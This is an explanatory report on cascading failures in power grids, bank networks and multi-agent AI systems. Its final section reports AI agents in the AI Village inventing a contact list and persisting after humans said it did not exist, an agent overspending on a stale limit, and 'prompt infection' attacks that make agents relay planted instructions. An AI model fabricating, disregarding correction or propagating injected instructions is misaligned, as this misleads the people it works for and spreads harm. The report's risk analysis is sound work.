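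They also had three maps of the same grid, with 1,553, 2,504 and 19,402 buses. They searched for parameters that would reproduce the records on the smallest map and found several sets that did, so the good match there is mostly the result of fitting. For the middle map, they changed only the two failure probabilities, using a rule set in advance that makes each inversely proportional to the number of lines. The results still matched the records well. This was a real prediction, but a modest one, because it concerned the same grid and the same records.

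On the largest map, the same rule failed "fairly badly". The researchers traced the problem to lines that branch out like trees at the edges of the grid. These make up 56% of the lines on the largest map and 11% on the smallest. When the researchers replaced each tree with a single node, the results matched the records again. They then restored the trees and divided $p_1$ by ten on those lines, and the full map matched the records too. They call the final agreement on blackout sizes very good, but they judge it from charts and give no statistic for the remaining gap.

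The fitted values of $p_1$ are hard to interpret as physical facts:

| Map of the western grid | Chance that an overloaded line fails at each step |
|---|---|
| 1,553 buses | 3.0% |
| 2,504 buses | 1.9% |
| 19,402 buses, main network | 0.28% |
| 19,402 buses, tree-like lines | 0.03% |

Using a more detailed model of the grid does not make a real line ten times less likely to fail. Carreras and colleagues reply that $p_1$ is a physical quantity, not an arbitrary one, but is poorly known because it combines several factors that nobody can measure directly. That is a fair defence of fitting it, but it also means that $p_1$ can compensate for mechanisms missing from the model, so a good fit doesn't show that the model includes the right ones.

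OPA did worse on how far outages spread across the network, a statistic that the researchers had not used to choose its parameters. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) found that OPA produced too few interactions between lines one or two steps apart and too many between lines four or five steps apart. Likely causes include OPA's poor representation of faults in protective equipment and parallel lines. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) added storms to the model, which improved the match on propagation but required new parameters that the researchers tuned to the same kind of records.

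A planner could reasonably use OPA to study whether faster upgrades would make large blackouts rarer in the long run, but the results on distance are a reason not to use it to choose which line to upgrade.

### Measuring the propagation rate from outage records

It is possible to measure how strongly outages spread without modelling the grid at all. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, used only the times of outages. If more than an hour passes between two outages, the second starts a new cascade. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new stage. The propagation rate $R$ is then

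$$R=\frac{\text{outages after the first stage}}{\text{all outages}}$$

$R$ is the number of outages that followed an earlier one, divided by the number that could have led to another. In Ren and Dobson's data, from a system of about 200 lines, 296 of the 396 outages occurred in the first stage of a cascade. The other 100 followed an earlier outage, so $R$ is 100/396, or about 0.25.

If each outage leads to $R$ more on average, one initial outage leads to $R$ outages in the next stage, $R^2$ in the one after, and so on. The average total is

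$$1+R+R^2+R^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

This holds only if $R$ is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and in a real grid the cascade would stop only when it ran out of lines or something else changed. The average total is also very sensitive to $R$ when $R$ is close to 1. Raising $R$ from 0.25 to 0.35 increases the total from 1.33 to 1.54, but raising $R$ from 0.85 to 0.95 increases the total from 6.7 to 20.

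Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, applied the method to 8,864 outages from a larger utility, of which 6,254 were initial outages. This gives an $R$ of 0.294, from which the model predicts an average of 1.42 total outages per initial outage. The records necessarily show the same average, because 1 − $R$ is by definition the share of outages that were initial, so the match is not evidence for the model.

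A constant rate does badly at reproducing how the outages are distributed, which is the main test. Dobson and Carreras found that the rate rose from 0.18 after the first stage to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 after the next three, then levelled off at around 0.75. The table shows the results of applying the constant and rising rates to the 6,254 initial outages.

| Later stage | Recorded outages | Constant rate of 0.294 | Rising rate |
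|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,143 | 1,841 | 1,126 |
| 2 | 434 | 542 | 428 |
| 5 | 95 | 14 | 113 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.03 | 27 |

With a constant rate, the model predicts about a thousandth of the outages that utilities saw in the tenth later stage, so the average of 0.294 is unsuitable for predicting long cascades. The rising rate does much better, although its match in the first four later stages is almost automatic because the rates were calculated from those same counts.

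The measured rate can rise even if no individual cascade speeds up. Suppose nine in ten initial outages happen in calm conditions with a constant rate of 0.12, and one in ten happens in a storm with a constant rate of 0.75. Calm cascades die out quickly, so the later stages consist mostly of storm cascades, and the measured rate rises from 0.18 to 0.38, 0.63 and 0.73, which is close to the real pattern. A utility should try to interrupt cascades early if they do speed up, but prepare for storms if the rise comes from this mix of conditions.

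Dobson's later study of 10,942 outages supports the importance of storms. Once a cascade had started, its chance of reaching ten or more stages was 3.7% in a storm and 0.4% otherwise. But a storm can also knock down two lines twenty minutes apart, and the method would count this as propagation even if the first outage did not contribute to the second. The records therefore do not distinguish contagion from a shared cause, a problem that also arises with banks that own similar assets. Ren and Dobson caution that their model does not imply that one outage causes the next.

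### How well did the method predict outage counts?

Ren and Dobson used $R$ and the number of initial outages in each cascade to calculate how many cascades should reach each total size. The calculated counts passed a standard statistical test against the records, but the test put all cascades of five or more outages into one group, so it is a weak check on the largest ones. Dobson and Carreras used the rising rate and found a good match to their larger data set. Both studies took their rates from the same years as the outcomes, so the match shows that the model can describe the records but not that it can forecast the next ten years.

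The method needs little data. With one year of data from the smaller system, about 25 cascades, the estimate of $R$ had a standard deviation of 0.14, so an estimate of 0.25 would be compatible with an average total from about 1.1 to 1.6. Ren and Dobson calculated that this single year would still estimate the chance of a large cascade more precisely than counting large cascades over nine years, provided that the distribution of initial outages was already known and the model was right.

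Dobson estimates that 1,000 cascades are enough to find the probability of a long cascade to within a factor of 1.5. The utility had 6,687 cascades in 14 years, so recording 1,000 would take about two years. The paper gives 1.3 years because it uses the utility's 782 outages a year as the number of cascades. Two years is still practical for a utility that wants to know whether its grid is becoming more fragile. The estimate assumes that long cascades follow the same curve as short ones, which is easier to accept for a cascade of ten stages than for a blackout of half a continent.

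### Why matching the sizes is not enough

The distribution of blackout sizes cannot show whether a model correctly predicts where a cascade will go. If a model reproduced that distribution perfectly and someone shuffled the names of all its lines, the distribution would stay the same, but the model would now be wrong about almost every line.

Very different mechanisms can produce the heavy tail found in blackout records, where very large blackouts are more common than conventional risk analysis predicts. OPA produces it with line overloads and slow upgrades. The simulator in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) includes more ways for equipment to fail but doesn't simulate decades of growth, and its blackout sizes also correlated well with historical trends. Dobson and Carreras's model doesn't represent electricity, yet it produces a similar pattern in the number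 of lines lost.

*Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek et al., 2016), a review by a working group of the engineering association IEEE, describes a good statistical match with real blackouts as encouraging but not proof that a simulation is valid. A clear mismatch is more informative, because a tool that produces no heavy tail in blackout sizes cannot be right about long cascades.

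They also warn against requiring a model to reproduce a past blackout exactly. A line carrying slightly more than its limit may disconnect in one simulation and hold in another, which changes everything that follows. The same can happen on a real grid on two similar days. Engineers did reproduce the blackout of August 1996, which cut off 7.5 million customers in western North America, but only after substantially adjusting their models. Reproducing a blackout this way helps explain that event but doesn't show how well the model would predict another.

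### How far do rival tools agree?

*Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies* (Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2018), also from the IEEE group, compares several tools on the same small test grid, RTS-96. These tools calculate a series of stable states and skip the seconds in between. The results shared trends but differed in places, and the researchers concluded that an engineer's choice of tool could change the recommendations. That is a serious problem for a utility deciding which line to reinforce.

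Cotilla-Sanchez (2024), in *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, added two simulators to the comparison, one of the same type as the earlier tools and one that also models the seconds after each failure. Both simulated the failure of every pair of the grid's 120 lines and of an equal number of random triples. The first produced blackout sizes in the middle of the earlier tools' range. The second gave similar results for small and medium blackouts but a higher probability of very large ones. Some of the earlier tools produced cascades that disconnected over 100 lines, and Cotilla-Sanchez doubts that a simulation is still meaningful at that point.

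Both new simulators came close to the historical distribution of blackout sizes over part of the range. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the historical blackouts happened on much larger grids and Cotilla-Sanchez had to rescale them to fit the test grid. Every simulation also began with two or three failures, however unlikely the combination, so the comparison can test the shape of the distribution but not how often blackouts happen.

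Cotilla-Sanchez also uses a stricter measure of agreement between two simulators, which is the number of later failures that both predict divided by the number that at least one predicts. If one simulator predicts the loss of lines 1, 2 and 3 and the other predicts the loss of lines 2, 3 and 4, they agree perfectly on size but score only 50%, because they share two of four lines. This measure is more relevant to decisions about particular lines.

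### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. Together they had been using about 31,500 MW, according to figures from the trade publication Digital Substation. The official investigation, published the following March by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), found that several causes combined to produce a rapid rise in voltage and a cascade of power plants disconnecting.

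The cascade depended on reactive power, a part of alternating current that does no useful work but affects the voltage. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Many Spanish plants were absorbing it that day. They also had automatic switches, called relays, that disconnected them if the voltage got too high. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

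ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the timing of the main events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

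The three groups of plants produced about 2,000 MW, or 6% of the demand that was then lost. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) uses the investigation's figures to trace the reactive power. Many renewable plants absorbed a fixed amount of reactive power for each megawatt they produced, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell by about 500 MW in the minute before the cascade, they absorbed roughly 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) less. The disconnection near Granada removed another 165 megavars of absorption.

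Standard overload models do not represent plants disconnecting because the voltage is too high. The DC formula includes voltage angles but not voltage levels, so no choice of $p_1$ could make OPA simulate these disconnections. Albustami and Taha make the same criticism of cascade studies in general, which mostly follow overloaded lines.

An overload model would even get the direction of some effects wrong. In OPA, lighter loads on the lines make a cascade less likely, but in Spain they helped to cause one, because a lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies more reactive power than it uses. Earlier on the day of the blackout, operators had calmed oscillations in the grid with steps that also reduced the load on some lines and raised the voltage. Cutting off customers relieves overloaded lines in OPA, but in Spain and Portugal automatic cuts could not stop the collapse.

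Measuring the propagation rate would not have helped either. Only 24 seconds passed between the first major disconnection and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. Dobson's method puts outages less than a minute apart in the same stage, so it would treat the lines lost in those seconds as initial outages and find no propagation among them. The method also counts line outages, while this cascade spread mainly through power plants.

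OPA estimates how often large blackouts occur, whatever their cause, so a single blackout cannot refute it. But its parameters can make up for missing mechanisms only if those mechanisms were already at work when the records were made. ENTSO-E calls the Iberian blackout the first of its kind, and Albustami and Taha expect conditions like those in Spain to become more common as grids change. If they do, past frequencies may be a poor guide to future ones, even if OPA matches them exactly.

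More detailed simulators can represent such a cascade if they include the right relays. Cotilla-Sanchez's second simulator had relays for low voltage, but the list of relays used in its tests includes none for high voltage. Albustami and Taha built a method for high-voltage cascades. In tests on four standard grids and a 2,000-bus grid, it flagged every event that made another plant disconnect within the seconds it covered. But they designed it after the blackout and checked it against simulations, so it has yet to predict a real cascade.

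The method also requires the voltage at which each plant's relay will act. In Spain, many of these settings did not meet the official requirements or suit the needs of the grid, and some relays measured the voltage inside the plant, where grid operators could not see it. Albustami and Taha's method therefore identifies plants whose data are too poor to call them safe. An operator can ask those plants for their settings before it has a reliable estimate of the chance of a blackout.

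## Is it better to ask what would break the system than to forecast losses?

Grid operators could have asked how far the voltage had to rise before Spanish power plants disconnected, without knowing how often it would rise that far. Reverse stress testing applies the same idea to banks. It starts with an unacceptable outcome, such as the failure of several banks, and works back to the smallest or most plausible shocks that would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a scenario and calculates the losses.

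Reverse stress testing looks for the smallest shock that would break the system. It does not require a probability for each shock, which is one of the hardest inputs to estimate, but it still requires a correct account of how failure spreads. It is therefore better than loss forecasting at finding weaknesses, but can be just as wrong about how serious they are.

### What regulators require

Britain's Financial Services Authority made reverse stress tests compulsory for many firms after the financial crisis. Firms had 12 months to start identifying the scenarios most likely to make their business models unviable (Hamilton, 2010). A firm becomes unviable when the market loses confidence in it and others refuse to trade with it or fund it, which can happen well before its capital runs out. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, now supervises the largest firms, and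 its *Reverse stress testing* (2023) requires the firms it covers to test their business plans to failure.

In a 2026 reverse stress test, the European Central Bank required each of 110 banks to design a geopolitical scenario that would lower its core capital ratio by at least three percentage points. *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB, 2026) reports that when national banking sectors lost capital over the past 15 to 20 years, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points in a year. The required fall was therefore somewhat larger than in a typical crisis.

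Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB points out that a bank may need an implausibly large shock either because it is safe or because its model is not sensitive enough to adverse conditions. A supervisor cannot tell which from the size of the shock alone.

These tests also examine one bank at a time. Many of the 110 banks planned similar emergency measures, which may work less well if many banks use them at once. A bank cannot see this from its own balance sheet, but the Bank of England's exploratory scenario could reveal such conflicts by comparing firms' plans.

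### The smallest shock to 44 European banks

Grigat and Caccioli (2017), in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, applied the idea to a whole network. They looked for the smallest shocks to outside assets that would cost every bank at least a chosen share of its equity, such as 10%. Losses spread by a version of DebtRank:

$$h_i(t)=\beta\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{w_i}\,h_j(t-1)+u_i(t)$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the share of its buffer that bank $i$ has lost by round $t$, and $A_{ij}/w_i$ is its claim on bank $j$ relative to that buffer. $\beta$ is the share of a claim that creditors lose in a default, or 1 minus the recovery rate. $u_i(t)$ is the bank's loss on outside assets so far, again as a share of its buffer. Among all the paths of outside losses that reach the target by the final round, the method picks the one with the lowest value of

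$$K=\sum_i\sum_t \big[u_i(t)-u_i(t-1)\big]^2$$

Because the losses are squared, one large loss counts for more than several small ones with the same total, so "smallest" does not mean the least money lost.

Suppose all banks are alike, each has claims on other banks equal to its own buffer, and creditors recover nothing. With two rounds, the smallest shock that reaches the 10% target causes direct losses of 6% of each bank's buffer, 4% in the first round and 2% in the second. The first-round loss also causes write-downs of 4%, which brings the total to 10%. With 20 rounds, the paper's formula gives direct losses of 0.7%, because early losses pass round the network many times. The size of the smallest shock therefore depends heavily on the number of rounds, and the paper does not specify how long a round lasts.

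Grigat and Caccioli used the 2015 accounts of 44 listed European banks. They reconstructed the individual loans from each bank's totals, assuming that every bank lent to every other. A version with 60% of the possible links gave similar results.

The largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix of claims relative to buffers was 1.38. As in other forms of DebtRank, even a tiny shock keeps growing if $\beta$ times this number exceeds 1. The system therefore becomes unstable if creditors recover less than about 28% of their claims. The researchers found almost the same pattern with data for 2014 and 2016, so the study shows no trend in how large a shock the banks could withstand.

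The recovery rate also affects the policy advice. Grigat and Caccioli added 5% to the banks' total capital and compared giving most of it to the banks that received the largest shocks in the worst case with raising every bank's capital by 5%. The targeted policy worked much better when the system was unstable, while the uniform increase worked slightly better when it was stable. The comparison favours the targeted policy, because they measured its benefit in the same scenario they had used to choose the targets.

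The ranking of banks by the size of their shocks is more robust. In the preprint, Grigat and Caccioli changed each bank's equity at random by up to 10%, and banks moved 0.8 places in the ranking on average and six at most. Ten of the 15 European banks that regulators classified as globally important in 2015 were in the ranking's top 15. But all these checks used DebtRank, so they do not show that another model would rank the banks the same way.

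Grigat and Caccioli suggest treating their results as lower limits on the shock needed to cause a crisis, since DebtRank tends to give higher losses than other models. The limit would be reassuring if it were high, but it is close to zero in the unstable case. In the stable case, a smaller shock could do the same damage through fire sales, which the model leaves out.

### The worst price changes within a limit

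Another way to search for dangerous shocks is to calculate how much damage price changes of a limited size could do. In *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks*, Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov (2026) consider banks that owe each other money and hold some of the same assets. Their method covers every combination of price changes within a limit $\varepsilon$, called the radius, which the user chooses. The limit can apply to each price separately or to the sum of all the changes. Payments follow the Eisenberg–Noe rule, except that banks pay outsiders before they pay each other. The loss is the total unpaid debt between banks.

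The largest radius at which every bank can still pay in full is

$$\varepsilon^*=\min_i \frac{r_i}{s_i}$$

where $r_i$ is what bank $i$ would have left after paying all its debts if the other banks paid it in full, and $s_i$ is the most it can lose per unit of radius. The minimum covers only banks that owe money to other banks.

Suppose the outside assets of all five banks in the star are the same kind of mortgage. The hub has a buffer of 10 and loses 1.5 for each 1% fall in the value of mortgages, so $\varepsilon^*$ is 6.7%. Each small bank could withstand a 10% fall if it had no claim on the hub, but with that claim it fails at 8.6%, because the hub can no longer pay it in full.

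Beyond $\varepsilon^*$, the worst-case loss rises in straight segments, each steeper than the last. At each bend, the set of defaulting banks changes or a different combination of price changes becomes the most harmful. This pattern holds up to a second threshold, beyond which some price change would leave a bank unable to pay even its outside creditors. After that, the curve can flatten or jump.

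In the study's example of a jump, banks A and B owe each other 1, and each has 0.6 left from its outside assets after paying outsiders. If A then loses 1.2 on an asset, it can pay B only 0.4, which is just enough for B to pay A in full. If A loses slightly more, B falls slightly short too, so A can pay even less. The shortfalls grow until A pays nothing and B pays only 0.6, so unpaid debts jump from 0.6 to 1.4.

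The jump leaves almost nobody worse off, though it looks catastrophic. Both banks had already lost all their equity, and A's outside creditors lose only the tiny amount by which its loss exceeded 1.2. The extra 0.8 consists entirely of debts between the two banks. It would cost real money only if defaults were expensive, and the model includes no default costs.

Up to the second threshold, standard optimisation software can find the exact worst case even in large networks. Beyond it, the software also has to find which banks pay nothing to other banks. There are 256 possible patterns of non-payment for eight banks and more than $10^{106}$ for 353. Calafiore and colleagues traced the exact curve for six banks exposed to a single asset, and exhaustively checked individual shocks for eight banks. They consider it practical to check every pattern for every possible price change only in very small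 networks.

For larger networks, they calculate lower and upper limits on the worst-case loss. The lower limit is the loss from the most harmful shock found in a set of trials, and the upper limit is a loss that no allowed shock can exceed. In networks of 25 and 353 banks with five assets, the two limits were almost identical at up to three times the second threshold. For the larger network, the worst-case loss at that point was 8.2% of all debts between banks, and the upper limit took 21 seconds to calculate. But every network in the study was artificial, and finding the model's worst case precisely does not make the model more accurate about real banks.

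### Searching simulations for simple conditions

Scenario discovery suits models with many uncertain inputs. A modeler runs the model hundreds or thousands of times with different inputs, marks the runs that end badly, and searches for simple conditions that separate them from the rest. Two measures show how well a set of conditions does this:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{bad runs that meet the conditions}}{\text{all bad runs}}$$

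$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{bad runs that meet the conditions}}{\text{all runs that meet the conditions}}$$

Bryant and Lempert (2010), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, studied a proposal for the United States to get a quarter of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They varied nine inputs over 882 runs, and the policy was very expensive in 89 of them. A search of their data can find four conditions that together hold in 67 of those 89 runs (75% coverage). The conditions hold in 87 runs overall, so 77% of the runs that meet them are very expensive (the density). Roughly, the conditions are that biomass is scarce, backup supplies of it are costly, demand hardly falls when prices rise, and fuel from plant fibre is not especially cheap. A policymaker can discuss these conditions without knowing the probability of each run.

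The usual search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the range of one input, choosing the slice that most increases the share of bad runs among those left. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) compares it with decision trees, which often achieve better coverage and density but can produce too many separate sets of conditions to interpret.

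PRIM can also produce conditions that only reflect noise. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), a set of slides, describes a test by Bryant and Lempert that estimates how likely each condition is to have appeared by chance. A modeler can then discard the conditions that fail the test.

The star network shows the trade-off between the two measures. Suppose the hub's loss can be anything from 0 to 150 and each small bank's buffer anything from 2 to 8, with the same buffer at all four. If the modeler spreads the runs evenly over these ranges and uses the Eisenberg–Noe rule, the results are:

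| Condition | Coverage of small-bank failures | Density |
|---|---|---|
| The hub loses more than 38 | 100% | 63% |
| The hub loses more than 80 | 85% | 85% |
| The hub loses more than 122 | 40% | 100% |
| The hub loses more than 80 and buffers are below 5 | 50% | 100% |

A supervisor who wants an early warning would prefer the first condition, and one who can intervene only when failure is certain would prefer the third or fourth. But density depends on the range of losses the modeler sampled, so a density of 85% does not mean that the small banks have an 85% chance of failing once the hub has lost 80. If the modeler had sampled losses only up to 100, the density of the second condition would be 62% for the same banks.

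### The same banks under different rules

A reverse stress test can produce almost any result for the star, depending on how losses spread. The table shows the smallest loss at the hub that makes all four small banks fail when each has its usual buffer of 5.

| Rule for spreading losses | Smallest loss at the hub |
|---|---|
| DebtRank, zero recovery | 5 |
| Default cascade, zero recovery | 10 |
| Eisenberg–Noe, outsiders paid first | Just above 30 |
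| Eisenberg–Noe, half a unit of bankruptcy costs per unit of shortfall | About 57 |
| Eisenberg–Noe | Just above 80 |
| DebtRank, 60% recovery | No loss is large enough |

The network's weak point also depends on the model. Under Eisenberg–Noe, the smallest total loss that makes the small banks fail is little more than 20, from direct losses of just over 5 at each. Under DebtRank with zero recovery, a loss of 5 at the hub is enough. A regulator who could afford to protect only one part of the network would therefore protect the small banks' own assets under the first model and the hub under the second.

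Some of these disagreements are easier to settle than the probability of a crisis. A lawyer can find out whether the hub must pay outsiders before other banks, which determines whether the figure is 30 or 80. The regulator can also look for measures that work under every rule. A small bank with a buffer above 10 would survive the hub's failure in every row of the table, because it cannot lose more than its claim of 10. But the bank would have to more than double its buffer, and it might still fail in a fire sale.

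### Choosing what to fix without probabilities

When shocks are of the same kind, a regulator can often decide which weakness to fix first without knowing the probabilities. A loss of more than 30 at the hub must be at least as likely as a loss of more than 80, because every loss above 80 is also above 30. A weakness that requires only the smaller loss is therefore at least as likely to cause trouble as one that requires the larger.

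Comparing different kinds of shock, such as a cyberattack and a fall in property prices, does require some view of their likelihood, but a rough one may be enough. A safeguard that fully prevents a loss is worth its cost if

$$\text{annual probability of the shock}>\frac{\text{annual cost of the safeguard}}{\text{loss it prevents}}$$

Suppose one safeguard costs 1 a year and prevents a loss of 100 if a particular shock hits, while another costs 5 a year and prevents a loss of 50 from a different shock. The first is worthwhile if its shock has more than a 1% chance of happening each year, and the second if its shock has more than a 10% chance. If experts agree only that each probability is between 2% and 8%, the regulator should pay for the first safeguard and not the second, even without knowing which shock is more likely.

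This reasoning fails if the range of probabilities is too wide or the estimated loss is wrong. If the first safeguard prevented a loss of only 25, the probability would have to exceed 4% to justify it, and the experts' range would no longer be enough to decide whether it does.

The objection is also right that some judgement about likelihood always remains. Any search for the smallest shock needs a measure of size, and the choice of measure is partly a judgement about which shocks are plausible. If a user of Calafiore and colleagues' method applies the same percentage limit to every price, a 20% fall in government bonds counts as no more extreme than a 20% fall in shares. The ECB dealt with a similar problem by comparing the banks' shocks with historical data, which is reasonable but makes the test depend again on how often such shocks occurred in the past.

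Judging a short list of dangerous scenarios is still easier than estimating a probability for every possible shock, and it can be enough to decide which banks to inspect or which contracts to examine. A regulator choosing between capital requirements of 13% and 14% needs more than such a list. Almost any requirement leaves some shock that would break the system, so the regulator has to decide which shocks are too unlikely to prepare for.

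## What would count as an exposure and a loss among AI agents?

Banks record the amounts they lend each other, but nobody records what is at stake when one AI agent relies on another's answer, so a modeler has to define exposures and losses before measuring them. The rules for banks can't be used unchanged, because a failed bank's creditors share its shortfall, whereas a wrong answer can do its full harm to every agent that receives it.

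### Four agents and one order

Suppose a company uses four agents to buy ten laptops at $1,000 each. A researcher finds a supplier and a price, a writer drafts the order, a checker compares the order with the company's request, and a payer sends the money. The payer can spend up to $20,000 per order.

| Term | Meaning in this system | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Each running agent | Agents |
| Link | A message, tool call or shared file through which one agent can affect another | Links |
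| Failure | An output that breaks a requirement set in advance, such as an order for 20 laptops | Wrong outputs accepted |
| Exposure | The most the company can lose at one agent if another fails. At the payer, this is $20,000 per order if the checker fails | Dollars, hours or records |
| Buffer | The trouble an agent can absorb and still do its job, such as $500 of slack in the budget or two spare days before a deadline | Same as exposure |
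| Loss | The harm that remains after refunds and corrections | Dollars misspent, hours of outage or records disclosed |

The definition of a link follows *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The definition includes shared files because one agent can mislead another through one without sending it a message. The agents own nothing, so every loss falls on the company or on someone it deals with.

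The checker lowers the transmission probability. If it catches 90% of wrong orders, it stops those completely, lets the rest through at full size, and is still there for the next order, whereas losses use up a bank's buffer. A spending limit caps the exposure, and a right to cancel the order raises the recovery rate. Treating all three as one "buffer" would hide these differences.

### Which incident is the worst?

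The table compares four incidents that could happen in such a system.

| Incident | Wrong outputs accepted | Money misspent | Agent-hours of outage | Records disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong delivery charge gets into 40 orders | 40 | $400 | 0 | 0 |
| The payer relies on an outdated spending limit | 1 | $10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Four agents search for a list that does not exist | 4 | $0 | 32 | 0 |
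| The writer sends a supplier its rivals' quotes | 1 | $0 | 0 | 25 |

A different incident ranks first on each measure. The first and last incidents are invented for this comparison. The second adapts a hypothetical case from the 2026 framework, in which a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit during a several-day negotiation, but the agent checks its authority only at the start. In the table's version, the agent spends the full $20,000.

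The third incident is based on a real one from a public experiment called the AI Village. OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list, and another agent created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, and each lost more than eight hours, even though humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

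Even when every loss is converted to dollars, the ranking depends on the prices assumed. If an agent-hour costs $100 and a leaked quote costs $200, the outdated spending limit is the worst incident, at $10,000, and the leak is second, at $5,000. If a leaked quote costs $500, the leak is the worst, at $12,500. Leaked quotes have no market price, so the company has to choose one.

Losses also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend asking how far harm can spread, how quickly it develops, whether it is reversible and whether it can set off other failures. A supplier might refund $10,000 within a week, but if it has learned its rivals' prices, nobody can undo that disclosure.

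The amplification ratio can also be undefined when losses are measured in dollars. If the researcher reports the wrong quantity and nobody acts on it, the company loses no money, so the loss with the links removed, which the ratio divides by, is zero. Counting wrong outputs avoids this. If the researcher's error spreads to the other three agents, four outputs are wrong instead of one, and the ratio is 4.

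The 2025 report proposes a "financial amplification factor" for a similar case. A forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and other agents then order materials, schedule overtime and book trucks. The factor is the total cost of the misreading in dollars. It would help the manufacturer decide how much to spend on checking for such errors, but it is a cost per error, so it can't be compared with a bank's amplification ratio.

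### Debts are divided, but errors are copied

Some obligations between agents resemble debts. Suppose a supplier's agent has collected $40,000 in advance payments, and the supplier fails with only $20,000 left. If the buyers rank equally and there are no other creditors, they recover half their money. Promised work can resemble a debt too. A seller that promised 100 hours of computing but can deliver only 60 leaves its customers 40 hours short in total. With escrow, a third party holds the payment until delivery, so the buyer's money depends on the escrow service instead of the seller. The Eisenberg–Noe model can describe unpaid debts of this kind, with the companies behind the agents as its nodes.

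Unlike a shortfall, an error is not used up when an agent passes it on. The table compares a $10,000 shortfall with a wrong price that makes every recipient overpay by $1,000.

| Number of recipients | Total loss from the shortfall | Loss for each | Total loss from the wrong price | Loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 40 | $10,000 | $250 | $40,000 | $1,000 |

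More links spread the shortfall more thinly, but they multiply the cost of the wrong price if each recipient acts on it separately. If four agents use the price for the same order, the company overpays only once.

Agents also copy malicious instructions, but an attacker can design these to spread. In a "prompt infection", an agent reads text that makes it pass the same instructions to other agents. The 2026 framework cites a study that found 506 attempts to plant instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A transmission probability measured on accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to how attacks spread, especially because attackers can change their wording when a defence works.

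If an error leads agents to adopt a wrong convention and store it in shared files, new agents can pick it up after the original agents have gone. Correcting the original agents is therefore not enough to stop it from spreading.

An outage can also hit many agents without passing from one to the next. If all four agents in the ordering system use the same model provider, an interruption there stops them all. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which models how a compromised AI vendor affects banks, cites research that distinguishes three ways cyber incidents spread, through lost availability, corrupted data and lost trust.

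AI agents can copy each other's errors, which undermines applying the theoretical results about debt networks to them. Losses are conserved in the Eisenberg–Noe model because creditors divide a fixed shortfall, whereas every agent that receives a wrong answer can adopt the whole error. Glasserman and Young's limit on amplification requires each round of losses to be smaller than the last. If an agent sends an error to three others and each has a 50% chance of adopting it, the error causes 1.5 new errors on average. If the agents that adopt it do the same, each round is larger on average than the last, and the sum in the proof grows without limit. This conclusion is an inference from how the proofs work.

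Simpler limits still hold. The number of wrong agents cannot exceed the total number of agents. If the payer can spend at most $20,000 a day in total, wrong orders cannot make it misspend more than that in a day, however many agents accept them. A company can enforce this cap without knowing how errors spread. No equivalent cap exists for data that has already left the company, because anyone who has it can copy it again.

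### How HalluProp calculates the risk

HalluProp, a model from July 2026, estimates how likely each agent is to give a false or unsupported answer before any of them starts work. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, combine two kinds of probability:

$$h_i=1-(1-\pi_i)\prod_j\big(1-t_{j\to i}\,h_j\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ ends up wrong, $\pi_i$ is the probability that it makes an error of its own, and $t_{j\to i}$ is the transmission probability from agent $j$ to agent $i$. The product covers every agent $j$ that sends messages to agent $i$. An agent is right only if it makes no error of its own and adopts none from the others.

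Suppose the researcher reports to the writer and the writer reports to the checker. Each agent has a 5% chance of making its own error, and each link has a 50% chance of passing an error on.

1. The researcher is wrong 5% of the time.
2. The writer avoids its own errors 95% of the time and the researcher's 97.5% of the time. It is therefore right 92.6% of the time and wrong 7.4% of the time.
3. The same calculation with 7.4% in place of 5% makes the checker wrong 8.5% of the time.

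In a longer chain, the risk would level off at about 9.5%. The links raise the expected number of wrong agents from 0.15 to 0.21, so the amplification ratio is 1.4. If only the last agent's output matters, the ratio is 1.7.

HalluProp estimates these probabilities, so the user doesn't have to supply them. It estimates $\pi_i$ by comparing the agent's role description with the question, and $t_{j\to i}$ from both agents' role descriptions and how many links they have. Lin and colleagues trained it first on errors that agents made before communicating, then on errors they made after exchanging messages.

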